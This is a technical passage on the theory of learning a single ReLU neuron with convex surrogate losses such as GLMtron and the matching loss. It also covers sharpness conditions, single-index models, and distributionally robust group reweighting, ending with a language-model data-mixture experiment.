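On the two-point data, with label 1 at x = 1 and label K > 1 at x = −1, the surrogate is a single parabola,

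S(w) = ¼w² + ½(K − 1)w,

with its minimum at w = −(K − 1). The squared loss there is ¼[1 + 1] = ½, which is twice OPT for every K above 1. For K = 10, the three points compare as follows:

| Point | What it minimises | Squared loss |
|---|---|---|
| w = 1 | F, locally | 25 |
| w = −9 | S, globally | 0.5 |
| w = −10 | F, globally | 0.25 |

Every stationary point of the convex surrogate is globally optimal for the surrogate, but not necessarily for the squared loss. If the learner switches to the squared loss after reaching −9, gradient descent continues to −10.

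The minima of the two objectives can also be far apart. If the second input is moved to x = −0.1 and given the label 5, the best neuron is w = −50, with loss 0.25, but the surrogate's only minimum is at w = 0.5, where the squared loss is 6.31. More generally, if the second input is −1/(2K) with label K, the surrogate's minimum stays at 0.5, and the squared loss there is more than K² times OPT. Given the hardness results for unrestricted inputs, no convex function that a learner can minimise quickly could avoid all such failures.

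### Matching loss, Isotron and GLMtron

The idea goes back to Auer and colleagues, who proposed it in 1995 as a remedy for the exponentially many local minima that they had found. For a differentiable, increasing activation φ, a label y and an output ŷ, they define the matching loss

∫ (φ(z) − y) dz, taken from φ⁻¹(y) to φ⁻¹(ŷ).

If φ is the identity, this is half the squared error. If φ is the logistic function, it is the entropic loss, or cross-entropy, so logistic regression is a special case. The ReLU has no inverse at zero, and later papers start the integral at 0 instead. Where the inverse exists, starting at 0 changes the loss only by a term independent of w.

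On their two-example data set for the logistic neuron, the squared error has two minima, but the matching loss has only one, near w = 0.013. The squared error at that point agrees to two digits with its value at the better of its two minima. The matching loss also has no flat regions away from its global minimum.

Two later algorithms use the same update. Kalai and Sastry introduced Isotron in 2009 for labels that come from a neuron with an unknown non-decreasing activation. It alternates between fitting the best non-decreasing function of w·x to the labels and updating w with the resulting errors. In 2011 Kakade, Kanade, Shamir and Kalai introduced GLMtron for a known activation. GLM stands for generalized linear model, the statistical name for a function σ(w·x) with known σ. *Agnostically Learning Single-Index Models using Omnipredictors* (Gollakota, Gopalan and colleagues, 2023) describes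 GLMtron as gradient descent on the matching loss with step size 1. As *Approximation Schemes for ReLU Regression* points out, the original proofs track the squared loss directly instead of using the surrogate, much as in the analysis of the perceptron.

A short argument explains why these methods need so little from the inputs when the labels are noiseless. Since σ never decreases and never changes faster than its argument,

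∇S(w)·(w − v) = E[(σ(w·x) − σ(v·x)) (w·x − v·x)] ≥ E[(σ(w·x) − σ(v·x))²] = 2F(w).

On the squared loss, the same inner product controls only the error on active inputs. Here it controls the whole loss, so every stationary point of S fits the data perfectly. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality also gives ‖∇S(w)‖² ≤ 2κF(w). With step size η ≤ 1/κ, each step therefore lowers the squared distance to v by at least 2ηF(w), and the best of the first T iterates has

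F(w) ≤ ‖w₀ − v‖²/(2ηT).

If the inputs lie in the unit ball, κ is at most 1 and the step size η = 1 is allowed. Starting from zero with a true vector of length 1, gradient descent then reaches a loss of 0.001 in at most 500 steps. This holds in any dimension, with no condition on how the inputs are spread.

Several of the earlier proofs use the convention σ′(0) = 1. With this convention, the gradient of the squared loss at w = 0 includes every input, so the first step of gradient descent from w = 0 is also a step on the surrogate.

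### What arbitrary labels cost

With arbitrary labels, the gradient of S at the best neuron w* is E[(σ(w*·x) − y) x]. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, its length is at most √(2κ·OPT). The rest of the gradient at w is what it would be if w* had produced the labels. Let w′ be a minimum of S, where the two parts cancel. As before, G is the loss measured against the outputs of w*. The noiseless argument then gives

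2G(w′) ≤ √(2κ·OPT) ‖w′ − w*‖.

If w′ can be far from w*, this bound is of order √OPT, not OPT. In the example with inputs 1 and −0.1, the distance between w′ and w* is 50.5 and the bound is G(w′) ≤ 12.7, while G(w′) is actually 6.3.

Gollakota and colleagues prove a similar bound. For labels between 0 and 1, weights of length at most B and inputs with bounded second moments, they reach a loss of order B√OPT. Their algorithm does not need to know the activation. It finds a single predictor, which they call an omnipredictor, that competes with the best linear function on every matching loss. This predictor need not be a neuron. They also adapt the 2022 hardness theorem of Diakonikolas and colleagues to show that efficient algorithms cannot avoid some dependence on B under these assumptions.

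The result is much better if the activation's slope always lies between some α > 0 and β. The matching loss of every example then lies between 1/(2β) and 1/(2α) times its squared error, because a change of u in the output requires a change of between u/β and u/α in w·x. Minimising the matching loss therefore gives a squared loss of at most (β/α)·OPT for any input distribution. For a leaky ReLU with slope 0.1 on negative inputs, the factor is 10. Frei, Cao and Gu proved a corresponding constant of 12,002 for gradient descent on the squared loss.

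For the ReLU, α is zero and the factor 1/α is infinite. A leaky ReLU with a small slope α approximates the ReLU better as α shrinks, but the factor grows. The best compromise is an α of order √OPT/B, which leaves a loss of order B√OPT.

To improve √OPT to OPT, one has to bound the distance between w′ and w*. Suppose that for some μ > 0

∇S̄(w)·(w − w*) ≥ μ‖w − w*‖²,

where S̄ is the noise-free surrogate, which has the outputs of w* as its labels. Then the minimum w′ satisfies ‖w′ − w*‖ ≤ √(2κ·OPT)/μ. Together with the bound on G(w′) and the triangle inequality, this gives

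F(w′) ≤ (1 + √(κ/μ))² OPT.

In the example with inputs 1 and −0.1, μ is only 0.005, so the bound is 122·OPT. The actual ratio is 25.

### Symmetric inputs

The surrogate becomes very simple if x and −x are equally likely. The average of σ(w·x)² is then half the average of (w·x)², so

S(w) = ¼E[(w·x)²] − w·E[yx].

This is a quadratic function. If the covariance is the identity, its minimum is at w′ = 2E[yx], and a single gradient step of size 2 from zero reaches it. For other covariances, w′ is twice the weight vector of ordinary least-squares linear regression.

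With identity covariance, κ = 1 and μ = ½, so F(w′) is at most (1 + √2)² ≈ 5.8 times OPT. The same factor holds for every symmetric distribution with finite second moments, because a linear change of variables turns its covariance into the identity without changing the neurons or their losses. The bound doesn't require the inputs to have light tails or a density near the origin. When the labels are noiseless, OPT is zero, so w′ fits them perfectly.

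This covers the inputs that Wu, Zou and colleagues studied, which lie on both sides of each axis. The update that succeeded in their experiment is GLMtron, which omits the factor 1(w·x > 0).

It also covers the Gaussian example with label x₁ for positive x₁ and 0.1|x₁| for negative x₁, where the squared loss has a local minimum with loss 100·OPT. The surrogate's only minimum is 0.9v, where the squared loss is 0.005, or 2·OPT.

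### Strong convexity and the 2020 approximation schemes

Log-concave inputs need not be symmetric. For them, *Approximation Schemes for ReLU Regression* (by Diakonikolas, Goel, Karmalkar, Klivans and Soltanolkotabi) proves that S is strongly convex, meaning that

(∇S(u) − ∇S(w))·(u − w) ≥ μ‖u − w‖²

for all u and w, with μ independent of the dimension. Log-concave distributions with identity covariance put enough probability near the origin for two neurons with different weights to have clearly different outputs.

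The paper describes the minimum of S through Chow parameters, the entries of the vector E[σ(w·x)x]. The gradient of S is this vector minus E[yx]. Minimising S therefore means finding a neuron with the same correlations with the inputs as the labels have. This is a useful target because of strong convexity. If the Chow parameters of two neurons differ by a vector of length δ, the mean squared difference between the neurons' outputs is at most δ²/μ. (The paper prints the constant as μ, not 1/μ, but the theorem is not affected.)

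The resulting algorithm is GLMtron with a projection onto a ball. For bounded labels, it reaches a loss of at most a constant multiple of OPT, plus ε, with about d/ε² examples, up to logarithmic factors. A direct analysis would require about d⁴ examples, because the sample gradient isn't uniformly accurate in all directions. The proof avoids this by showing that the sample gradient is unlikely to underestimate the gradient's component along the line to the minimum.

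The paper also shows how to replace the constant with 1 + η for any fixed η > 0. It assumes inputs with Gaussian-like tails, labels between 0 and 1 and a best neuron of length at most 1. The surrogate first provides a vector w within order √OPT of w*. This divides the inputs into three regions according to w·x, with a threshold t proportional to √OPT:

- If w·x > t, the best neuron is almost always active, so least squares finds a linear function that does at least as well.
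- If w·x < −t, the best neuron's output is almost always zero, so the algorithm outputs 0.
- In between, the algorithm fits a polynomial of degree 1/η³.

The combined function is not a ReLU neuron. For η = ½ the polynomial has degree 8 and, in 100 dimensions, 3.5 × 10¹¹ coefficients. The scheme is consistent with the lower bounds on reaching OPT + ε because, if OPT is a constant, this would require η of order ε, making the running time exponential in a power of 1/ε.

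### Sharpness under a margin condition

The theorem of Wang and colleagues on learning a neuron via sharpness, from 2023, replaces log-concavity with two weaker conditions. The first is a margin condition on the best neuron w*:

E[xxᵀ · 1(w*·x ≥ γ‖w*‖)] ≥ λI for some γ, λ > 0,

where the inequality means that every eigenvalue of the matrix on the left is at least λ. In words, the inputs on which the best neuron is clearly active must have a substantial component in every direction. The second condition limits the tails. For every unit vector u, the probability that |u·x| exceeds r is at most B/r^(4+ρ) for some constants B and ρ > 0.

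These conditions don't require a density, so discrete inputs can satisfy them, and the tails can be much heavier than exponential. Diakonikolas, Kontonis and colleagues considered well-behaved distributions, which have density at least L on squares of half-width R. These distributions satisfy the margin condition with γ = R/2 and λ = LR⁴/16.

Whether a discrete distribution satisfies the margin condition depends on w*. Wang and colleagues name the uniform distribution on the corners of the cube {−1, 1}^d as an example their theorem covers. For w* = (1, 0, …, 0), this distribution satisfies the condition with γ = 1 and λ = ½. For w* = (1, 1, 0, …, 0)/√2, however, the best neuron is active only if x₁ = x₂ = 1. All those inputs are perpendicular to (1, −1, 0, …, 0), so λ is zero. The surrogate still works because the corners of a cube are symmetric and the factor of 5.8 applies.

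Under the two conditions, the noise-free surrogate satisfies the inequality with μ from above for all w of length at most 2‖w*‖, a property called sharpness. Integrating the inequality along the line from w* to w shows that S̄(w) exceeds S̄(w*) by at least (μ/2)‖w − w*‖². Sharpness is weaker than strong convexity because it compares each point only with w*. In the one-point example, S is a straight line for negative w, so it isn't strongly convex, but it is sharp with μ = ⅓ for |w| ≤ 2. The bound on w is needed because the largest valid μ tends to zero as w goes to −∞.

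The proof starts from the fact that no input contributes a negative amount to ∇S̄(w)·(w − w*), so one can discard inputs. Take ‖w*‖ = 1 and keep only the inputs with w*·x ≥ γ:

1. If w·x > 0, both neurons are active and the contribution is exactly ((w − w*)·x)².
2. If w·x lies between −2r and 0, for a cutoff r ≥ 1, the contribution is (w*·x)(w*·x − w·x). The first factor is at least γ/(3r) times the second, so the contribution is at least γ/(3r) times ((w − w*)·x)².
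3. Inputs with w·x < −2r are rare because of the tail condition. If r is large enough, discarding them costs at most half of λ‖w − w*‖².

The total is at least (γλ/6r)‖w − w*‖². Unlike the earlier bounds for the squared loss, this one doesn't depend on the angle between w and w*, because the inputs in the second step now contribute.

The lower bound on μ is still pessimistic. For standard Gaussian inputs with γ = 1, λ is 0.159 and a cutoff of r = 2.9 is enough, which gives μ ≥ 0.009, while the exact value is ½. Using the bound instead of the exact value raises the guaranteed loss from 5.8·OPT to about 130·OPT.

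### Why the error stays of order OPT

With arbitrary labels, a learner can follow only the gradient of S, not that of S̄. The two gradients differ by the fixed vector ∇S(w*), which has length at most √(2κ·OPT). Within the ball, S is therefore still sharp, with half the constant, at every w at least 2√(2κ·OPT)/μ from w*. Closer to w*, label errors can cancel the gradient of S̄. The minimum of S can lie anywhere in this inner region, so more data or more steps do not bring w to w*. In the two-point example, where OPT = ¼, the minimum is at distance 1 from w*, and the inner region has radius 2.8.

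Wang and colleagues run gradient descent on S from zero, with a fresh batch of examples at each step and a cap on the size of the labels. The cap raises OPT by at most ε. Since w starts at distance ‖w*‖ from w* and moves closer, it stays in the ball of radius 2‖w*‖ where sharpness holds. The squared distance to w* shrinks by a constant factor per step until it is of order OPT + ε, so the number of steps grows only like log(1/ε).

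The 2020 paper instead finds a point where the gradient of S is very small. If ε is much smaller than OPT, such a point lies in the inner region, where sharpness can fail and gradient descent may need on the order of 1/ε steps. Wang and colleagues never need to minimise S precisely, because every point in the inner region already has a loss of order OPT.

The number of examples needed depends on the tails of the input distribution. If they fall off exponentially, the algorithm needs d times a power of log(1/ε) examples. If the probability of |u·x| > r falls like r^(−k) with k > 4, it needs about d(1/ε)^(2/(k−4)), up to logarithmic factors. For ε = 0.01, that is 10,000d for k = 5, 10d for k = 8 and 2.5d for k = 14. The exponent comes from rare long inputs, which make the estimated gradient noisy. A batch must be large enough to average out inputs up to length (1/ε)^(1/(k−4)) in each direction,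 and the noise grows with the square of that length.

Diakonikolas, Kontonis and colleagues showed that gradient descent on the squared loss needs a similar number of examples for well-behaved distributions. The surrogate's advantage is that it works for more distributions. The proof also covers other non-decreasing activations with σ(0) = 0, if their slope is bounded and stays above some positive constant for positive arguments.

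### Learning the activation as well

In a harder version of the problem, both the weight vector w and the activation u are unknown, and the goal is to find the best function u(w·x). Statisticians call such a function a single-index model. *Robustly Learning Single-Index Models via Alignment Sharpness* (Zarifis, Wang and colleagues, 2024) gave the first efficient algorithm with a constant-factor guarantee for this problem. It works for the well-behaved input distributions and the same kind of activations as in the 2023 theorem. The constant does not depend on the dimension or on W, the bound on the length of w.

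The earlier sharpness inequality can fail if the current activation is wrong. Zarifis and colleagues give an example with Gaussian inputs and noiseless labels, where the true activation is u*(z) = az, the current one is u(z) = bz with b > 2a, and the current weights are w = ½w*. The inner product of the surrogate's gradient with w − w* is then −½(b/2 − a), which is negative, so a gradient step moves w away from w*.

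With a = 1 and b = 4, the step makes sense because the current model outputs twice the label, while the best vector for this activation, ¼w*, fits the data perfectly. The labels cannot determine the length of w, since rescaling the activation's argument can offset any change in length.

To handle this ambiguity, the algorithm replaces u before each gradient step with the activation that best fits the labels for the current w. Finding this activation is a convex problem, and high dimension doesn't make it harder because u is a function of the single number w·x. The algorithm also keeps the length of w fixed during a run, so only the direction changes. It repeats the run for a grid of lengths between 0 and W and keeps the best result.

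For an activation chosen this way, the surrogate's gradient points consistently away from w* unless the loss is already of order OPT + ε. The strength of this signal does not depend on the length of w, hence the name alignment sharpness. The fitted model's mean squared distance from the best model is at most proportional to ‖w − w*‖², so the activation improves along with the direction. The method uses on the order of d/ε² examples, up to logarithmic factors, times a power of W.

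Isotron similarly alternates between fitting the activation and updating the weights. The new result is that a version of this alternation tolerates arbitrary labels. Gollakota and colleagues make fewer assumptions about the inputs, but their bound is of order B√OPT.

### Activations that stay flat past zero

These constant-factor theorems require the activation to rise as soon as its argument is positive. A ReLU with a fixed negative bias does not. In the one-dimensional example from the lower bounds, the best neuron is σ(x − 4), and small wrong labels on the negative inputs make E[yx] zero. With the activation z ↦ σ(z − 4), the surrogate is

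S(w) = ½E[σ(wx − 4)²] − w·E[yx],

and since the second term vanishes, its minimum is w = 0. The learned neuron always outputs zero, and its loss is about a thousand times OPT. The labels enter the surrogate only through the vector E[yx], so minimising it cannot undo this kind of noise.

In 2025, Zarifis, Wang, Ilias Diakonikolas and Jelena Diakonikolas removed the restriction for Gaussian inputs in *Robustly Learning Monotone Generalized Linear Models via Data Augmentation*. Their algorithm achieves a constant factor in polynomial time for every known nondecreasing activation with bounded slope, including the ReLU with any fixed bias. It adds Gaussian noise to the inputs while keeping the labels, and reduces the noise during training. For a fixed input, averaging over the noise turns the activation into a smooth function with a positive slope everywhere, so even an input far below the threshold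 provides some information about the direction of w*.

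## Training against a shifting data distribution

Every guarantee so far compares the learned neuron with the best neuron for the distribution that produced the training data. If the mix of inputs changes later, a neuron with a low average loss can do badly. Suppose that standard Gaussian inputs come from two groups, nine tenths with label σ(x₁) and the rest with label σ(3x₁). For a > 0, the neuron with weights (a, 0, …, 0) has loss ¼(a − 1)² on the large group and ¼(a − 3)² on the small one. The average loss is lowest at a = 1.2, where the small group has loss 0.81. At a = 2 both groups have loss 0.25, and no neuron has a lower loss on its worse group.

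Distributionally robust training looks for the neuron with the lowest loss under the worst permitted change of mix. It solves a min-max problem:

minimise over w the maximum over p of F_p(w) − ν·D(p, p₀).

Here p₀ is the reference distribution that produced the data, p is a reweighting of it, and F_p(w) is the squared loss averaged over p. D(p, p₀) measures how far p is from p₀, and ν ≥ 0 sets how heavily that distance is penalized. The problem is close to ordinary training when ν is large, while at ν = 0 the worst-case p can put all its weight wherever the loss is highest. In this section, w* is the neuron that solves the min-max problem, p* is the worst reweighting against it (the target distribution), and OPT is the loss of w* on p*.

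The opponent may reweight individual examples or, when each example belongs to one of K known groups, only whole groups. *A variance reduced framework for (non)smooth nonconvex-nonconcave stochastic minimax problems* (2026) treats the group version as a case of a general min-max problem. The uses it lists include narrowing performance gaps between groups of patients and making language models robust to a shift in topic.

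### A stationary pair next to a perfect neuron

A natural method alternates between moving w to lower the weighted loss and moving the weights to raise it. When the loss isn't convex in w, general theory guarantees only a nearly stationary pair, where the gradient in w is small and changing the weights can't raise the loss much. Some results prove more about such pairs. For example, *A Scenario Approach to the Robustness of Nonconvex-Nonconcave Minimax Problems* (2025) bounds the probability that an ε-stationary pair computed from a sample violates the constraints of a fresh draw. The bound holds whichever algorithm found the pair, but it concerns the pair's robustness, not how close its loss is to optimal.

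If each of the two inputs in the two-dimensional axis data, (1, 0) and (0, 1), forms its own group, a stationary pair can fail to be globally optimal. At w = (0.707, −0.2), where gradient descent stopped earlier, the group losses are 0 and 0.25. With ν = 0, the worst-case weighting puts all the weight on the second group. The neuron is inactive on that group's only input, so the gradient in w is zero, and no other weighting gives a higher loss. So w and this weighting form a stationary pair, although v = (0.707, 0.707) fits both groups perfectly.

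A penalty doesn't help here, because the neuron fits the first group exactly. That group's gradient is therefore also zero, which makes the gradient in w zero for every weighting. So for any ν, w and its worst-case weighting form a stationary pair.

Without a penalty, worst-case weighting does more harm than ordinary training. Starting from (0.3, −0.2), ordinary gradient descent at least fits the first input. The group losses at that start are 0.083 and 0.25, so worst-case weighting puts all the weight on the second group. The neuron then never moves, because the larger of the two losses is 0.25 wherever w₁ ≤ 1.41 and w₂ ≤ 0.

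### What the usual citation supports

Two papers apply min-max training to a single neuron. Li, Diakonikolas and colleagues (2024), in *Learning a Single Neuron Robustly to Distributional Shifts and Adversarial Label Noise*, let the opponent reweight individual examples. Cao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Learning of a Group DRO Neuron* (DRO stands for distributionally robust optimisation), let the opponent reweight groups. Both papers state, citing Yehudai and Shamir, that reaching a stationary point is not enough to learn a ReLU neuron, even without distribution shift.

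They cite the theorem that, on noiseless axis data, gradient descent from a random start almost always ends at a bad stationary point. Such points therefore exist for some input distributions. Wang and colleagues cite the same work more precisely, saying that gradient descent succeeds for a natural class of distributions but fails in general. The two papers on shifting data also restrict the inputs, so the citation is enough only if bad stationary points still exist under those restrictions.

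Bad stationary points remain in the setting of Li and colleagues, who assume light tails and the margin condition of Wang and colleagues, with constants γ and λ, but only on the target distribution and only at w*. With noiseless labels, w* is the true vector v, which has zero loss under every reweighting, so the penalty keeps the target distribution equal to the reference. The two-dimensional axis data then satisfy the condition with γ = 0.7 and λ = ½, and (0.707, −0.2) is still a bad stationary point. In d dimensions the best constants are γ = 1/√d and λ = 1/d. As d grows, these constants shrink and the failure probability in Yehudai and Shamir's theorem approaches 1, but most random starts already fail at d = 2.

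Cao and colleagues require the margin condition in every group and for every vector w, which rules out the axis data. Suppose their condition holds and one neuron v fits every group exactly. At a stationary point w ≠ 0 of any weighted mixture of the groups, the active-input inequality implies that the neuron fits every active input. So w·x = v·x wherever w·x ≥ γ‖w‖, and by the margin condition these inputs have a substantial component in every direction. Hence w = v, and the only bad stationary point is the zero neuron. Nearly stationary points can still be bad. With Gaussian inputs, which satisfy the margin condition, one example is a tiny w pointing almost opposite v.

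With arbitrary labels, bad stationary points away from zero can exist even under this stronger condition. The Gaussian example with label x₁ for positive x₁ and 0.1|x₁| for negative x₁ has one whose loss is 100 times the lowest. Replacing 0.1 with a smaller positive number s makes this ratio 1/s², so no constant bounds it. The papers' claim is therefore right under both sets of assumptions, but the theorem Cao and colleagues cite does not explain why it is right under theirs.

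Stationarity also guarantees more than the claim suggests. Diakonikolas and colleagues bounded the loss at stationary points on the best neuron's side of the origin using an inequality that extends to groups. Let OPT_m be the loss of w* on its worst group. If every group's inputs are well-behaved, the inequality holds in each group with OPT_m in place of OPT, and therefore for every weighting of the groups. A stationary pair with w·w* ≥ 0 then satisfies ‖w − w*‖ ≤ √(2·OPT_m)/κ, where κ is the constant from the single-distribution case. On such data, a general min-max method would be good enough if w stayed on the same side of the origin as w*.

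### Reweighting single examples with a χ² penalty

Li and colleagues measure the shift by the χ² divergence. For a sample of N examples with weights p₁, …, p_N, this is the mean squared relative change in weight,

χ²(p, p₀) = (1/N) Σⱼ (N pⱼ − 1)².

The activation must be convex, in addition to meeting the conditions that Wang and colleagues impose. ReLU and leaky ReLU qualify.

If ν is large enough, the worst-case weights have a simple form. An example with loss f has its weight multiplied by 1 + (f − f̄)/(2ν), where f̄ is the mean loss over the sample. Substituting these weights shows that the opponent adds the variance of the losses, divided by 4ν, to the mean loss. At (0.707, −0.2) on the axis data, ν = 0.25 gives weights of 0.375 and 0.625 and a worst-case value of 0.125 + 0.016 = 0.141. (Both papers drop the ½ from the loss, so their ν is twice as large.)

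The algorithm is primal-dual, meaning that it updates the neuron and the example weights together. It starts from w = 0 and equal weights and repeats these steps:

1. Average the surrogate gradient (σ(w·x) − y)x over the examples with their current weights.
2. Extrapolate by adding a multiple of the change in this average since the previous iteration.
3. Move w against the result and project it back onto a ball of radius W.
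4. Shift weight towards examples on which the new neuron has a high loss, while staying close to the previous weights.

The surrogate gradient includes inactive inputs, so training no longer stalls at the bad pair on the axis data. With all the weight on the second group, the surrogate gradient at (0.707, −0.2) is (0, −0.707). A step of size 1 raises the second weight to 0.507, and the next step makes it exactly right. Putting extra weight on the neglected input now corrects the neuron faster. Li and colleagues bound the squared loss directly instead of minimising the surrogate, and the surrogate gradient arises from that bound.

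### The gap function

Write L(w, p) for the penalised loss F_p(w) − ν·χ²(p, p₀). The proof tracks the quantity

Gap(w, p) = L(w, p*) − L(w*, p).

This compares the learned neuron under the target weights with the best neuron under the current weights. If the loss were convex in w, the gap could never be negative. For a ReLU neuron it can be, so Li and colleagues first have to bound it from below:

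Gap(w, p) ≥ ½c₁‖w − w*‖² + ν·(squared distance between p and p*) − C·OPT.

The first term comes from sharpness. On the target distribution, the mean squared difference between the outputs of w and w* is at least c₁‖w − w*‖² for every w of length at most 2‖w*‖. Label errors add a cross term, which is at most of order √OPT·‖w − w*‖ by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. The second term arises because p* maximises a strongly concave function, so moving away from p* lowers the function by at least an amount quadratic in the distance moved.

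This argument needs sharpness only under p*, so the other reweightings may have poorly spread inputs. Applying it to a finite sample takes extra work, because the worst reweighting of the sample isn't a sample from p*. Li and colleagues use the explicit formula for the weights to show that averages under this reweighting are close to averages under p*.

An upper bound on the gap requires a lower bound on L(w*, p) that uses only quantities at the current w. A convex function lies above its tangent lines, but the squared loss of a ReLU neuron can fall below them. In the one-point example with x = 1 and y = 1, the tangent at w = −1 is flat at height ½, while the loss at w* = 1 is 0. The surrogate gradient at w = −1 is −1, and the line through the same point with this slope reaches ½ − 2 = −1.5 at w*, which is below the loss. Li and colleagues prove that, in general, the line with the surrogate's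 slope lies below the loss at w*, up to an error term.

Part of that error term grows with the χ² divergence between the current weights and p*, because the current weights may concentrate on the examples that w* fits worst, even though its errors are small on average under p*. The penalty has to cancel this part, so ν must be at least a constant times the root mean square of the losses of w* on the target distribution, divided by c₁.

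Combining the bounds over k iterations gives, for a ReLU,

¼c₁‖w_k − w*‖² ≤ D₀/A_k + 60B·OPT/c₁ + ε,

where B describes the tails of the inputs, D₀ depends on the starting point, and A_k is the sum of the step sizes. The step sizes grow geometrically, so D₀/A_k soon becomes negligible. Sharpness holds only for ‖w‖ ≤ 2‖w*‖, and the run stays in that ball only because it converges, so Li and colleagues prove both facts together by induction.

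The result is ‖ŵ − w*‖² ≤ C·OPT + ε after on the order of d·log(1/ε) iterations, with about d/ε² examples. The loss on p* and the worst-case value are then also within order OPT + ε of those of w*. The proof first limits the size of the labels, as Wang and colleagues do. (Both papers on shifting data print this step with a maximum where it needs a minimum.)

### How large a shift the theorem covers

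The required penalty is so large that the distribution can shift only slightly. For Gaussian inputs and a ReLU, c₁ can't exceed ¼, because the mean squared difference between the outputs of w and w* is exactly ¼‖w − w*‖² when w = −w*. Even with c₁ = ¼ and B = 1, ν must be at least 78 times the root mean square loss of w*. The worst-case reweighting then changes an example's weight by only about 1% in root mean square. The paper's formula for c₁ gives about 0.000001 for Gaussian inputs, which allows only much smaller shifts.

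A learner that ignores such a small shift still has the same kind of guarantee. Li and colleagues show that every example keeps at least half of its reference weight, so the loss of w* on the reference data is at most 2·OPT. The surrogate argument in the previous section works for any comparison neuron with a small loss and sharpness around it, even if that neuron is not the best one for the data. Sharpness carries over from p* to p₀ because the two are close. Gradient descent on the surrogate, without reweighting, therefore also ends with ‖w − w*‖² of order OPT + ε.

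Li and colleagues describe their result as new even for noiseless labels and Gaussian inputs. In that case, GLMtron already finds w*, which is the true neuron and has zero loss under every reweighting.

### K groups without a minimum penalty

Cao and colleagues remove the lower limit on ν, so the opponent can put all the weight on one group. The reference distribution is an equal mixture of K groups. The penalty can be the χ² divergence or the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is Σᵢ qᵢ log(K qᵢ) for group weights q₁, …, q_K. Without a penalty, the benchmark OPT_m equals the loss of w* on the target distribution.

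Their main new tool, which they call linearisation, is a simpler lower bound on the loss of w*. For a ReLU, write r = σ(w·x) − y for the neuron's error on an example. The lemma bounds r(σ(w*·x) − σ(w·x)) from below by r(w* − w)·x, averaged over a group and up to an error term. Convexity gives a start:

- If r ≥ 0, the ReLU lies above its tangent at w·x, so the left side is at least r·σ′(w·x)(w* − w)·x.
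- If r < 0, the tangent at w*·x gives the same bound with σ′(w*·x), because multiplying by a negative number reverses the inequality.

The proof then replaces σ′ with 1, which leaves a remainder r(σ′ − 1)(w* − w)·x. The error r splits into the error of w* and the difference between the two neurons' outputs. Since the ReLU never decreases, the difference contributes a non-negative amount, which the proof can drop. The remaining term involves only the errors of w*, and the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality bounds it by order √OPT_m·‖w − w*‖. This term is zero when the labels are noiseless.

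This bound doesn't depend on the group weights the opponent chooses, because w* has a loss of at most OPT_m on every group. The χ² term that forced Li and colleagues to use a large ν doesn't appear.

Cao and colleagues also extrapolate the group weights instead of the gradients. Each step in w uses

q̃ = q_t + θ(q_t − q_{t−1}),

where θ is a ratio of step sizes, to anticipate the opponent's next move. For a model with d parameters, extrapolating the gradients means keeping an extra vector of length d, whereas this method keeps only K extra numbers. It also fits more easily with standard optimisers such as Adam.

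Extrapolated weights can be negative, which complicates the proof. If a group's weight falls from 0.3 to 0.1 and θ = 1, its extrapolated weight is −0.1. Multiplying by a negative weight turns a lower bound on that group's loss into an upper bound on its weighted loss. The proof therefore applies the linearisation with the true weights and introduces the extrapolation afterwards.

With a KL penalty, the update of the group weights has a closed form. It raises each old weight to a power of at most 1, multiplies the result by an exponential of the group's loss, and rescales the weights to sum to 1. A power below 1 pulls the weights towards equality, and without a penalty the power is 1.

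The final guarantee is ‖ŵ − w*‖² ≤ C·OPT_m + ε, with about d/ε² examples from each group. The number of iterations grows like the smaller of log(1/ε)/√ν and √K/ε, so it stays finite at ν = 0. According to the paper, the total of Kd/ε² examples matches the best possible rate for convex losses without a penalty, up to logarithmic factors. An error bound in terms of OPT when ν is large remains open.

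### What one group alone achieves

The guarantee for groups does not show that reweighting helps the worst group. The paper assumes that w* has a loss of at most OPT_m on every group and that sharpness around w* holds on every group. Surrogate descent on a single group alone therefore already ends with ‖w − w*‖² of order OPT_m + ε. By the analysis of Wang and colleagues, this takes about d examples, up to logarithmic factors, instead of Kd/ε².

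The two Gaussian groups from the start of this section illustrate this. With ν = 0, the best neuron has a = 2, and OPT_m is 0.25. A learner that trains only on the group with labels σ(x₁) finds a = 1, which has loss 0 on that group and 1 on the other. The worst-group loss is then four times the best possible, and the squared distance to w* is 4·OPT_m. This satisfies a constant-factor guarantee with constant 4, although the learner did nothing about the shift. Cao and colleagues prove a guarantee whose constant is above 15,000 for Gaussian inputs, even with the most favourable c₁.

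The theorem shows that the min-max algorithm converges to a neighbourhood of w*, which general theory for nonconvex problems does not guarantee. Proving that reweighting beats ordinary training in the worst case would require a much smaller constant.

### Opponents that replace examples

An adversary who only reweights the data can't create new examples. Das, Chatterjee and Batra (2026), in *Convex Basins in Single-Index Model Loss Landscapes*, let the adversary alter both the inputs and the labels of a constant fraction of the examples. The clean inputs are Gaussian, and the noise can be heavy-tailed. The paper gives an algorithm whose running time and number of examples are nearly linear, for a broad class of non-monotonic functions of w·x.

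Their proof also relies on more than stationarity. Even with corrupted data, the squared loss is convex within a distance of the true vector that does not shrink as the dimension grows. A spectral method robust to corruption finds a starting point inside that region.

### Reweighting text sources in language-model training

Cao and colleagues also tried their group update on a large language model, where each group is a source of training text. They started from Sheared-LLaMA-1.3B, a 1.3-billion-parameter model pruned from LLaMA2-7B, and continued pre-training it on six text sources from the public RedPajama collection. Their baseline was the Sheared LLaMA project's rule for adjusting the share of each source during training, which they call DoReMi. They replaced this rule with the KL-penalised, extrapolated update and left all other training settings unchanged.

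They evaluated both models on 11 tasks at checkpoints between 16.8 and 92.4 million tokens. At most checkpoints, the new rule had higher mean accuracy, by 0.04 to 0.96 percentage points. It reached 47.87% at 33.6 million tokens, and the baseline needed at least 1.5 times as much training to reach the same accuracy.

At the last checkpoint, mean accuracy was 49.87% with the new rule and 48.91% with the other rule. BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, accounts for about two thirds of that difference, with accuracy rising from 56.39% to 63.64%. The average gain on the other ten tasks was 0.34 points. The new rule did better on six of the 11 tasks, worse on four, and tied on one. Its largest loss was on TruthfulQA, where accuracy fell from 23.62% to 22.15%.

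The paper presents these runs as a preliminary exploration, and they test little of the theory. The theorem covers one neuron trained with the surrogate gradient, not a language model. The reported score is also an average over tasks, whereas the method is designed to lower the loss on the worst text source.
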